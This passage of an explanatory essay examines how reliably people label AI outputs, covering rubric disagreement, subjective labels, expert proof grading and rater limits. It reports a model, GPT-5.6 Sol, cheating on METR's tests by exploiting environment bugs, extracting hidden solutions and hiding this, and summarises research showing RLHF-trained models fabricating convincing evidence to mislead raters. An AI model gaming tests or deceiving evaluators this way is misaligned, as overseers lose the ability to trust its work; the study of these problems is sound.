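The model's answer explains the spacing but gives no warning. If the grader thinks it also presents 4 grams as safe for the man, the answer scores −5 out of 12, or −42%. If the grader thinks it only states the general limit for adults, the answer scores 4 out of 12, or 33%. Scoring each criterion separately shows exactly where two graders disagree, but one disagreement about a heavily weighted criterion can still change the score considerably.

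Physicians have judged whether models' answers meet HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses where their labels differ. In 94.1% of cases exactly two physicians gave a label, so most disagreements are ties. Differences between criteria and between physicians left 81.8% of the variation unexplained, and allowing for how each physician interpreted particular criteria didn't reduce this share. The variation therefore seems to depend mostly on the particular conversation and answer. No physician labelled the same case twice, so it isn't possible to separate settled differences of opinion from momentary lapses.

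### Labelling sentences or whole answers

A rubric also has to specify how much text each label covers. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared rating an answer as a whole with rating up to six of its sentences separately. The study used 100 questions from real patients, each with three answers, one from physicians and one each from the language models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three of the six participating physicians rated each answer.

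The table gives agreement as Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement is one divided by the number of categories. For sentences, the researchers calculated kappa both from the sentence ratings and after combining those ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on each answer.

| What the physicians judged | Whole answers | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the medical content is correct | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
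| Whether it addresses the question | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Whether it communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The high figures for correctness may partly reflect chance agreement, because Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for a very common category. Two raters who each picked 97% of sentences at random and marked them correct would reach about 0.91. In the combined verdicts, an answer failed if any of its rated sentences was incorrect. The same random raters would reach only about 0.44 on these verdicts for six-sentence answers, while the physicians reached 0.88. This suggests that judging sentences did help the physicians agree on correctness. The size of the improvement is less certain, since the whole-answer ratings had three levels and the combined verdicts had two.

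Bologna and colleagues suggest that physicians can check a factual claim on its own but need to see how the sentences fit together to judge relevance. A missing warning is also hard to find by checking sentences one at a time. Every sentence in the paracetamol answer could be correct for most adults, but the answer is dangerous because it omits a warning. The physicians agreed poorly with each other on how well answers communicated risks, whichever of the two methods they used.

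Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. Ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with those based on six, so the researchers recommend rating only a sample of sentences to save time. Sampling is reasonable for measuring average quality but risky for finding rare harms. If one of an answer's eight sentences is dangerous, a random sample of three will include it only 38% of the time.

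### Rubrics that people and models write

Language models can write rubrics much faster than experts can. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether these rubrics contain the right criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs, each made up of two answers to one instruction and a human judgement of which was better. They chose difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or looked more professional.

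Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, so that they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they preferred. A senior reviewer merged the two lists, kept the criteria the annotators agreed on and dropped any that were subjective or unnecessary.

The researchers then asked two people to choose the better answer in 100 of the pairs.

| Who chose | With a rubric that people wrote | With a rubric that Gemini wrote |
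| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini, Google's language model | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Guessing would give 50%. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 61% runs from about 51% to 70%, so people with a generated rubric may have done little better than chance. The study didn't test people without a rubric, so it doesn't show how much a good rubric helps them.

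The generated rubrics often contained the wrong criteria. Across five generation methods, between 54% and 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and the best method recovered only 54% of the human criteria. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, while the generated one gave credit for assuming 3% and calculating correctly. Raters could therefore apply either rubric consistently and reach opposite conclusions about the same answer.

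A good list of criteria may not be enough if it doesn't specify how to combine them. Zhang and colleagues found that automated graders sometimes identified that an answer had failed an essential requirement but still chose it because its explanation was clearer. In another case, both answers met every criterion and the rubric had no tie-breaking rule, so the grader used one that wasn't in the rubric.

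### One set of test runs, three results

The choice of definition can matter far more than raters' mistakes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

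METR (2026) published three estimates from the same data.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The first puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the last amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Raters could have agreed perfectly about which attempts were cheating, and the estimates would still have been this far apart. In the running example, by comparison, one rater's mistakes change the score only from 5% to 5.9%. (The comparison is loose, because a time horizon rises steeply when a model succeeds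 at the longest tasks, while a percentage can't.)

Counting cheating as failure is right for measuring whether the model did the work, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several long tasks that are especially informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

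METR had a standard rule before it saw these results, so it could not pick the most striking number. It also published the alternatives, so readers can see how much the rule matters. Evaluators could do the same for any borderline category that might change their conclusion.

### Whether tighter rubrics sacrifice validity

Evaluators can nearly always raise agreement by making a rubric more specific, but the labels may then no longer measure what they intended. Suppose the rubric for the running example defines an answer as harmful only if it recommends a dose above the limit on the packet. Thirty of the 50 harmful answers do this, and none of the harmless ones do. Every rater can apply the rule perfectly, so they could agree on every label while marking the other 20 harmful answers as harmless.

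| | Original rubric | Packet-limit rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kappa between two raters | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Harmful answers that one rater finds | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Wrong labels from one rater | 29 | 20 |
| Wrong labels from a majority of three | About 6 | 20 |

With a single rater, the tighter rubric produces fewer wrong labels. But all of its errors are harmful answers labeled harmless, and adding raters can't correct them because every rater makes the same ones. The raters would agree perfectly and report that 3% of answers are harmful.

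*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Six pairs of researchers rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and how human they seemed. The pairs started from the same one-line definitions but never talked to other pairs. After each batch of 50 replies, the two members of a pair discussed their disagreements and agreed on rules for similar cases, much as judges build up common law.

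Two of the pairs relabelled the same replies after each discussion until their average kappa reached 0.7. Even then, members of different pairs generally agreed less with each other than with their own partners. When labelling information content, one pair looked at how specific a reply was, while the other looked at its length and factual accuracy. The remaining four pairs moved on to new replies after each discussion and never reached 0.7.

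Private rules can change which model looks best. Among ten sources of replies, one of them human, GPT-3 had the highest average score for information content under the fourth pair's guidelines but only the ninth highest under the sixth pair's. The fourth pair gave a relevant reply at least a 3 even if it contained nothing new, while the sixth pair counted how much new information each reply contained.

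The agreement was also hard to pass on in writing. The researchers gave each pair's final guidelines to crowd workers selected for agreeing closely with that pair on a pilot task. Among workers using the guidelines of the two pairs that had reached 0.7, kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.58. Much of the original agreement apparently depended on an understanding that the partners had not managed to write down.

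However, the study doesn't show that tighter rubrics always sacrifice validity. The pairs agreed fairly well on appropriateness without having compared notes, so some concepts are clear enough for separate teams to reach similar rules. Loose wording is a problem too, because if half the raters consider the man's drinking and the others ignore it, their average doesn't measure either standard. A narrow definition is also valid if the evaluators describe the result narrowly. In the invented example, they could accurately report that 3% of answers recommend a dose above the packet limit, but reporting that 3% are harmful would be misleading.

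The danger is greatest when evaluators replace what they care about with something easier to recognise. They can test for this by asking a second team to write its own rubric for the same purpose. If each team agrees internally but the two teams' labels differ, at least one rubric relies on private conventions. A specialist who has seen neither rubric can then judge the disputed answers. Lee and colleagues also recommend recording the discussions behind a rubric, so that outsiders can judge whether its rules make sense.

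### Whether evaluators should publish their rubrics

Publishing a rubric lets others label the same answers and check whether they get the same result. It also lets specialists object to bad rules. Without the published rubric, readers can't tell whether a model's score improved because its answers became safer or because the evaluators changed the definition of harm.

The main argument against publishing a rubric is that developers and users can satisfy its wording without meeting its purpose. Suppose a published rubric counts an answer as harmless if it includes a sentence telling the user to consult a doctor before acting. A developer trains its model to add this sentence to every answer, and 30 of the 50 harmful answers now pass. The reported rate of harmful answers falls from 5% to 2%, but many users will ignore the sentence and follow the dangerous advice.

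Platforms make a similar argument. Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations covers a list of groups and people. In 2021, Facebook was still deciding how much of the list to disclose, because it worried about the safety of its staff and about adversaries who would adapt. An earlier rule shows what narrow wording can miss. In 2019, Facebook banned only explicit praise and support for "white nationalism" and "white separatism". The auditors found that posts promoting the same ideology could stay up if they used neither term. They didn't show that users chose their words to avoid the ban.

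Evidence from recent model evaluations is also indirect. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited weaknesses in its test environment and extracted solutions that its testers had hidden. This shows that a model may pursue a passing result instead of doing the task, and that secrecy doesn't necessarily protect a test. But it is not a case of a developer training a model to satisfy a published rubric. SWE-bench Verified is more relevant to the risks of publication, since OpenAI abandoned it partly because models had seen some of its problems and solutions in training. However, those were the test's contents, and evaluators can publish their criteria without publishing every question.

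For most evaluations, the best compromise is to publish the full rubric, the rulings on borderline cases and a sample of labelled answers, while keeping most of the questions private. Others can then repeat the labelling on the sample. If a model does much better on the published questions than on similar private ones, it may have learned the published ones.

That comparison won't detect a model that has learned to satisfy the criteria themselves, because the model can satisfy them equally well on private questions. To detect such a model, evaluators need specialists to judge some of the answers without the rubric. In the example of the added sentence, 980 answers would pass, including 30 harmful ones. A specialist who reread 100 of the passing answers at random would find about three harmful ones on average, with roughly a 96% chance of finding at least one.

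## Disagreement that is not a mistake

Raters can read an item carefully, follow the same rubric and still disagree because they have different views of what is offensive or unfair. Evaluators who treat every disagreement as an error may pay for extra votes and meetings on a question that has no single answer. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a disagreement to values when one rater was just tired.

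Suppose a user asks a model for a joke about Catholics. The model replies that they go to confession on Saturday afternoon to make room for Saturday night. Evaluators ask 100 people, half of them Catholic, whether the joke is offensive. Forty label it offensive and 60 label it acceptable.

### Four causes and a test for each

| Cause | Test | Result that would point to this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
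| A slip | Ask the same raters again after a few weeks | Many raters change their own labels |
| An unclear rubric | Rewrite the rubric and have new raters label the joke | Raters mostly agree once the rubric specifies whether mild teasing counts |
| Missing information | Tell raters who wanted the joke and why | Nearly everyone accepts it for a Catholic's speech at his brother's wedding, and nearly everyone rejects it for a message taunting a colleague |
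| Different values or background | Compare groups of raters | 30 of the 50 Catholics object, but only 10 of the 50 others |

Evaluators should change one thing at a time. If they rewrite the rubric and explain the user's purpose at the same time, they won't know which change helped.

Asking twice also shows how much of a split comes from slips. If a rater departs from their usual label with probability p on each reading, two readings will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, applied this to a large set of online comments. On comments that divided people about as evenly as the joke, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes p about 0.176. With two possible labels, their formula for removing slips is:

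share who would usually object = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For the joke, this gives (0.40 − 0.176) / 0.648, or about 35%. Slips would therefore explain very little of the disagreement.

Unclear rubrics and missing information are easy to confuse. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if raters lack the context to tell what a speaker meant, and vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. If raters are judging whether a joke is offensive, explaining why the user wanted it removes the ambiguity but does not clarify what counts as "offensive".

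A better definition doesn't always reduce disagreement among raters. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving them a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

The form of the question can also create disagreement that looks permanent. Developers often train models on preference data, for which raters choose the better of two answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course label 720 pairs of answers. The raters chose between the two answers in a pair and, at another time, scored each answer from 1 to 5. Two people labelled each pair.

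When choosing directly, the two raters gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs. Each rater's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own scores on 60%. Changing the question therefore changed the labels almost as often as changing the rater, although the gap is wider in weighted kappa (0.50 for the same rater, 0.40 for two raters). Of the pairs that strongly divided raters in one format, only about a quarter did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have made the format matter more. Still, evaluators should ask about preferences in a second format before concluding that a disagreement will last.

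### Comparing groups of raters

In the invented example, 50 raters per group are plenty to detect a gap between 60% and 20%. Smaller gaps require more raters. If 50% of one group and 30% of another objected to the joke, evaluators would need about 93 raters from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels per item than most evaluations do. One set has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Excluding 19 raters removed for poor work, 104 people in the United States each rated every conversation for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

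The 104 raters included 21 to 25 people from each of four ethnic groups, and 13 multiracial people. With groups this small, only a very large gap, such as 30% against 70%, would be reliably detectable on a single conversation, so useful comparisons require combining many conversations.

Aroyo and colleagues found that, on a measure of reliability, Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. When agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed significantly more than other groups and multiracial raters significantly less. These results show how much raters within each group agreed, but not which group judged the chatbot most harshly.

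The researchers removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Removing raters for uniform labels is sensible in a set full of provocations, but in a milder set it could exclude someone who sincerely finds nothing unsafe.

Groups of raters can disagree because they know different things, even when they share the same values. Catholic raters, for example, might recognise the confession joke as an old insult that other raters have never heard. Evaluators could test this by explaining the joke's history to everyone and checking whether the groups still disagree. Comparing raters only by age or ethnicity could also miss personal experiences that affect their labels. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports some disagreement on 85% of the comments studied, and identifies raters' own experience of harassment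 as one influence.

### The case against a single reference label

If two people count the words in an answer and get different totals, at least one of them is wrong. It is less clear that either is wrong when they disagree about whether a joke is offensive, because there may be no fact about its offensiveness beyond how people judge it.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from observable to subjective. The scale runs from counting words to identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own beliefs and experience. For tasks in between, such as deciding what an unclear image shows, guidelines can define the task well but still leave some reasonable disagreement. Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to resolve disagreement about observable facts and preserve it on subjective questions.

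A majority vote discards information about how many people disagree. Suppose a model tells 1,000 jokes and 40% of people would object to each one. If everyone voted, the majority would label every joke acceptable, and the model would score 0% offensive even though listeners would object to 400 jokes on average. If 60% of people objected to each joke, the score would be 100%.

Gordon and colleagues measured how much disagreement among labelers matters for software that detects toxic comments. Their dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contained 1.8 million comments, each labeled by 4 to 10 people. They used a standard measure called ROC AUC, which is the chance that the software ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

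| | Against majority labels | Against individuals' own labels, with estimated slips removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A real toxicity classifier | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| An imaginary classifier that always knows the majority label | 1.000 | 0.734 |

The drop therefore reflects disagreement among people more than errors in the software. The imaginary classifier caught only 49% of individual "toxic" labels because many came from people the majority had outvoted. A similar imaginary classifier matched individuals' labels 99.7% of the time on identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a task where people mostly agree, but only 62.6% of the time on judging the credibility of news articles.

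The imaginary classifier's score of 0.734, which Gordon and colleagues describe as the highest possible, rises to 0.806 with another way of estimating slips. The classifier also gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Software that ranked comments by the share of people who object could score higher, because it would place a comment that offends 40% of people above one that offends nobody.

### How many raters a classifier is worth

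A classifier's score of 0.73 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. In *Survey Equivalence*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) propose comparing the classifier with panels of human raters. They set aside one rater's label for each item and test how well the classifier predicts it, then test how well panels of one, two, three or more other raters predict the same label. The classifier's survey equivalence is the size of the panel that predicts these labels as well as the classifier does.

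Suppose half of a model's jokes offend 80% of people and the other half offend 20%. Each panel predicts by majority vote.

| Who predicts the label | How often the prediction matches another rater |
| --- | --- |
| One rater | 68.0% |
| Three raters | 73.8% |
| Five raters | 76.5% |
| Someone who always knows the majority view | 80.0% |

A classifier that matches another rater 75% of the time predicts people's labels better than a panel of three raters, even though 75% may look mediocre. Four raters do no better than three if a coin toss settles ties, so the classifier also beats four. It is equivalent to about 4.45 raters, meaning it predicts as well as a survey in which five people label 45% of the jokes and four label the rest.

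Adjusted scores like Gordon and colleagues' can show that people disagree too much for any classifier to satisfy them. Survey equivalence is more useful for deciding whether software can replace a panel of raters. But it treats raters as interchangeable, so a classifier could perform as well as several raters overall while predicting one group's views very badly.

### When a policy or definition can settle the question

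Platforms and trial organisers have a good reply to the case against reference labels. A platform needs to know whether a post breaks its rules, not whether it offends the reviewer. Similarly, a cardiologist on an endpoint committee may think the 24-hour minimum for a heart failure hospitalisation is too strict, but would still be wrong to count a 20-hour stay.

The reply works less well for a policy term such as "dehumanising". Suppose a platform bans dehumanising speech about religious groups. A reviewer who shares an author's anger, and for that reason allows a post calling believers vermin, has made a mistake, whatever the reviewer's values. "Catholics are sheep" is harder to judge because it compares people to animals, but "sheep" is also a common word for followers, and Christians describe themselves as a flock. Two reviewers could reach opposite decisions and both defend them by citing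 the policy.

The platform could rule that any comparison with an animal counts as dehumanising. The post would then break the rule, and a reviewer who approved it would be wrong. But a reviewer who approved a post praising believers as lions would also be wrong. The ruling makes a single label legitimate for enforcement because the platform has the authority to choose, but it doesn't show that the platform has correctly identified what is dehumanising. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who were so focused on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as a crime drama.

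*Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) provides some indirect evidence from an experiment on the word "political". American crowd workers labeled tweets from a Russian influence campaign, some by answering the question "Is this political?" and others by applying Twitter's written policy. Two experts produced the reference labels. They agreed on about 76% of a first batch and, after discussing their differences, about 91% of a second.

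| Accounts that posted the tweets | Correct with the plain question | Correct with Twitter's policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aimed at liberals | 69% | 73% |
| Posing as news sources | 78% | 76% |
| Aimed at conservatives | 83% | 84% |

The written policy made little difference. But the experts had used a definition from political communication research, so a worker who applied Twitter's policy perfectly could still have been marked wrong.

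The researchers also combined the labels of two or three workers, counting a tweet as political if anyone in the group had labeled it political. Groups with mixed political affiliations had more than twice the odds of giving the correct label. This fits the idea that people from different backgrounds can catch one another's mistakes even when a definition determines the answer.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of this benefit. Groups of three are more likely to be mixed than groups of two, and the analysis did not adjust for group size. Counting a tweet as political if anyone in the group flags it should find more political tweets than one worker does, but the groups reportedly found only 35% to 41% of them, compared with 67% to 69% for individuals. Finally, the paper reports results from 468 workers, but 627 were hired and 190 were excluded for not giving consent, which leaves at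 most 437.

### When a rater could defend either label

Disagreement can also exist within one person. A rater may consider both "offensive" and "acceptable" reasonable labels for the confession joke. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Gordon and colleagues' method assigns each rater one usual label, so it can't capture this indeterminacy. They acknowledge that a person might have accepted the other label too.

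Most evaluations force raters to pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable. Suppose 100 people rate a joke, and 40 choose "offensive" while 60 choose "acceptable". If 25 of those 60 would also have accepted "offensive", then 65 people think "offensive" is a reasonable label, but the forced choices show only 40. The forced choices would be the same if all 60 were certain that the joke was fine. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices alone can't distinguish between these cases.

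Forcing a choice can also make two raters appear to disagree when they have the same view. Both may think a joke could reasonably be labeled "offensive" or "not offensive", but one habitually chooses "offensive" to be cautious while the other gives the joke the benefit of the doubt. Their labels will conflict every time, and asking them to label the joke again won't reveal why, because each will give the same answer as before.

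An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how this can affect the choice of an automated grader. The researchers had five language models label online comments for toxicity. The available data had merged two of the human raters' options, "not toxic" and "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many people in the merged group would also have accepted "toxic".

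If none of the raters would have answered differently without a forced choice, the grader that best matched the majority labels also came closest to people's views, agreeing with them on 61% of comments. If 30% would have answered differently, the same grader agreed with people's views on 55% of comments, while another agreed on 84%. The usual method of comparing graders with majority labels would still have picked the first grader, whose agreement rate is about 34% lower. The 30% is an assumption, so this result shows how much harm forced choices could do, not how much they usually do.

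Evaluators can account for this kind of disagreement by adding the option "both labels are reasonable" and telling raters when to use it. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, collecting one label per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a grader as collecting three without it.

### What to report when raters stay divided

If raters still disagree after the evaluators have checked for slips, clarified the rubric and supplied missing context, the evaluators should report the spread of labels. For 1,000 jokes, they might report that fewer than 10% of raters objected to 700 of them, 10% to 50% objected to 250, and more than half objected to 50. A majority vote would count only 5% of the jokes as objectionable and hide the 250 that a sizeable minority objected to.

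Reporting results by group matters most when the items concern a particular group or the model will serve different populations. In these cases, the overall figure depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of Catholics and 20% of other people object to the confession joke, the overall figure will be 40% for a panel that is half Catholic and 24% for one that is one-tenth Catholic. Evaluators should choose the groups before they see the labels, because with 20 groups a few may differ by chance. They should also publish the number of raters in each group.

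Sometimes a single decision is unavoidable, such as whether a platform should remove a post or a developer should release a model. Somebody then has to decide whose labels count and how many objections are too many. If the rule is to block any joke that at least a third of raters object to, the half-Catholic panel will block the confession joke and the other panel will allow it.

Gordon and others have developed jury learning, a method in which the people who use a classifier specify which kinds of raters should sit on the panel that decides each case. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), content moderators who tried it chose panels more diverse than the full set of raters who labelled the data, and 14% of decisions about toxicity changed. Without a neutral reference label, no one can establish whether those changes were improvements, but users can at least see who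 made the decision and object to the choice of panel.

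## Outputs that raters cannot check or that are shaped to please them

Second readings, adjudication and rubrics all depend on three assumptions: a careful rater can usually tell a good item from a bad one in the time available, nobody shaped the item to win the rater's approval, and error rates measured on one set of items apply to the next. These assumptions mostly hold for patients' records but often fail for language models' outputs.

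### When the rater lacks time or ability

A rater may have a complete 50-page mathematical proof and still be unable to judge it. By contrast, an endpoint committee that can't classify an event usually lacks something specific, such as a scan, and can ask the hospital for it.

Correcting a score for known error rates doesn't solve this problem. If raters catch only 30% of bad outputs and flag 20% of good ones, the formula divides by 0.10 instead of the running example's 0.78, which multiplies any sampling error in the observed rate by ten. If they flag good and bad outputs equally often, the divisor is zero and their labels contain no information about quality. Kappa would then be close to zero, unless the raters all relied on the same shortcut, such as trusting a confident tone.

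Raters may simply lack the time to check the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and deciding what to do next. Suppose an agent's transcript has 3,000 steps, one of them harmful, and a rater needs 10 seconds per step. Reading everything would take more than eight hours. A rater who reads 360 random steps in an hour has a 12% chance of seeing the harmful one. If two raters do this independently, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 23%.

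### Research papers graded by experts on the same question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used graders with unusual expertise. They took the research questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work on a scale from 1 to 6, as they would for a conference. They gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other's a 1, both clear rejections.

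These graders had spent months on the same questions. But the reviews took days, so the study covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. That is a fair answer for these two, but it would not be enough for a borderline paper.

The usual alternative is blind peer review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper but may have only a few hours to review it and know little about its exact subject. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested this process in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Both figures would hold if each committee accepted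 25% of papers, made up of 12.5% that both accepted and 12.5% that the other rejected. The committees would then agree on 75% of papers, but kappa would be only 0.33.

Kirgis and colleagues also found things in the agents' logs that a reader of the finished papers could easily have missed. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The team found no significant reward hacking, defined as hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper look better, but some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to it. Even raters who have read a whole log therefore need a rubric that defines misconduct.

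### Experts disagree about proofs too

Experts can disagree about the logic of a mathematical proof, even though a proof is either valid or not. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, had several experts grade the models' answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgements. The experts agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained faulty logic. Two graders who each reported faulty logic in a random 21% of answers would also agree about 67% of the time. Some second graders marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a theorem cited by the model exists and applies, a gap in knowledge that a clearer rubric would not have filled.

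Graders can also disagree on elementary work. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two people used the same detailed rubric to grade 171 student quiz answers and gave the same score about 45% of the time. Some of their disagreements are small, since the scale has several levels.

Researchers who grade AI proofs use many of the procedures described in earlier sections. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts scored proofs from 0 to 7 with a marking scheme for each problem. Two experts separately graded more than 40% of the proofs and flagged any difference of more than one point. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges marked each proof correct or incorrect, gave a written reason, and could mark their verdict as uncertain. They did so for less than 3% of proofs, which shows that they were confident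 but does not show that they were right.

Expert grading also takes a lot of labor. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, recruited 48 evaluators with at least some doctoral-level training and matched them to problems in their own fields. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The work took more than 1,000 hours.

### What it would take to check 722 manuscripts

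In July 2025, OpenAI was able to have its model's answers to six International Mathematical Olympiad problems graded by hand. Three former winners each graded the proofs independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most of them came from a model it had not yet made public.

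OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Some manuscripts are hard even for specialists to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

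If two experts each needed 40 hours to check a group of results, checking all 372 groups would take almost 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. Only a handful of people may be qualified to check some of the results.

Experts could instead estimate the error rate from a random sample. About 216 of the 372 main results had no complete computer-checked proof. If experts read 30 of these and found no serious errors, about 19 of the 216 could still be wrong, because a random sample of 30 would include none of those 19 about 5% of the time. This estimate assumes the experts would recognise every error in the proofs they read.

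The number of failed attempts also affects what share of published proofs are wrong. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and produces faulty proofs for the rest, and whoever selects the results accepts 98% of the correct proofs and 2% of the faulty ones. They will publish 294 correct proofs and 74 faulty ones, so about a fifth of the published proofs will be wrong even though the selector seldom makes a mistake. (These rates are invented and are not an estimate for OpenAI's release.) Publishing failed attempts helps readers judge how large this problem might be. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called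 on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

### Outputs trained to win approval

Content moderation is a closer precedent for evaluating language models than the review of patients' notes by an endpoint committee. Spammers rewrite posts until moderators stop removing them, while doctors don't normally write notes to get them past a committee. Training can similarly shape a model's outputs around raters' weaknesses, even if nobody intends it to.

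Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of wrong answers that look right, training rewards those answers too.

Suppose that training removes the 30 recognisable harmful answers in the running example but leaves the 20 that look harmless to every rater. The true harmful share falls from 5% to 2%, but the raters' sensitivity falls from 48% to zero. They now flag about 20 answers, all of which are harmless. Correcting for their usual error rates then gives an estimated harmful share of about 0%.

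Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes raters worse at judging outputs. They trained small language models for two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and raters with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

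The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.

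| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All outputs misjudged, before | All outputs misjudged, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

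(The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Raters approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. In the second row, raters misjudged more than half of the trained model's outputs, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading models fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that raters tried.

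### A challenge to the result

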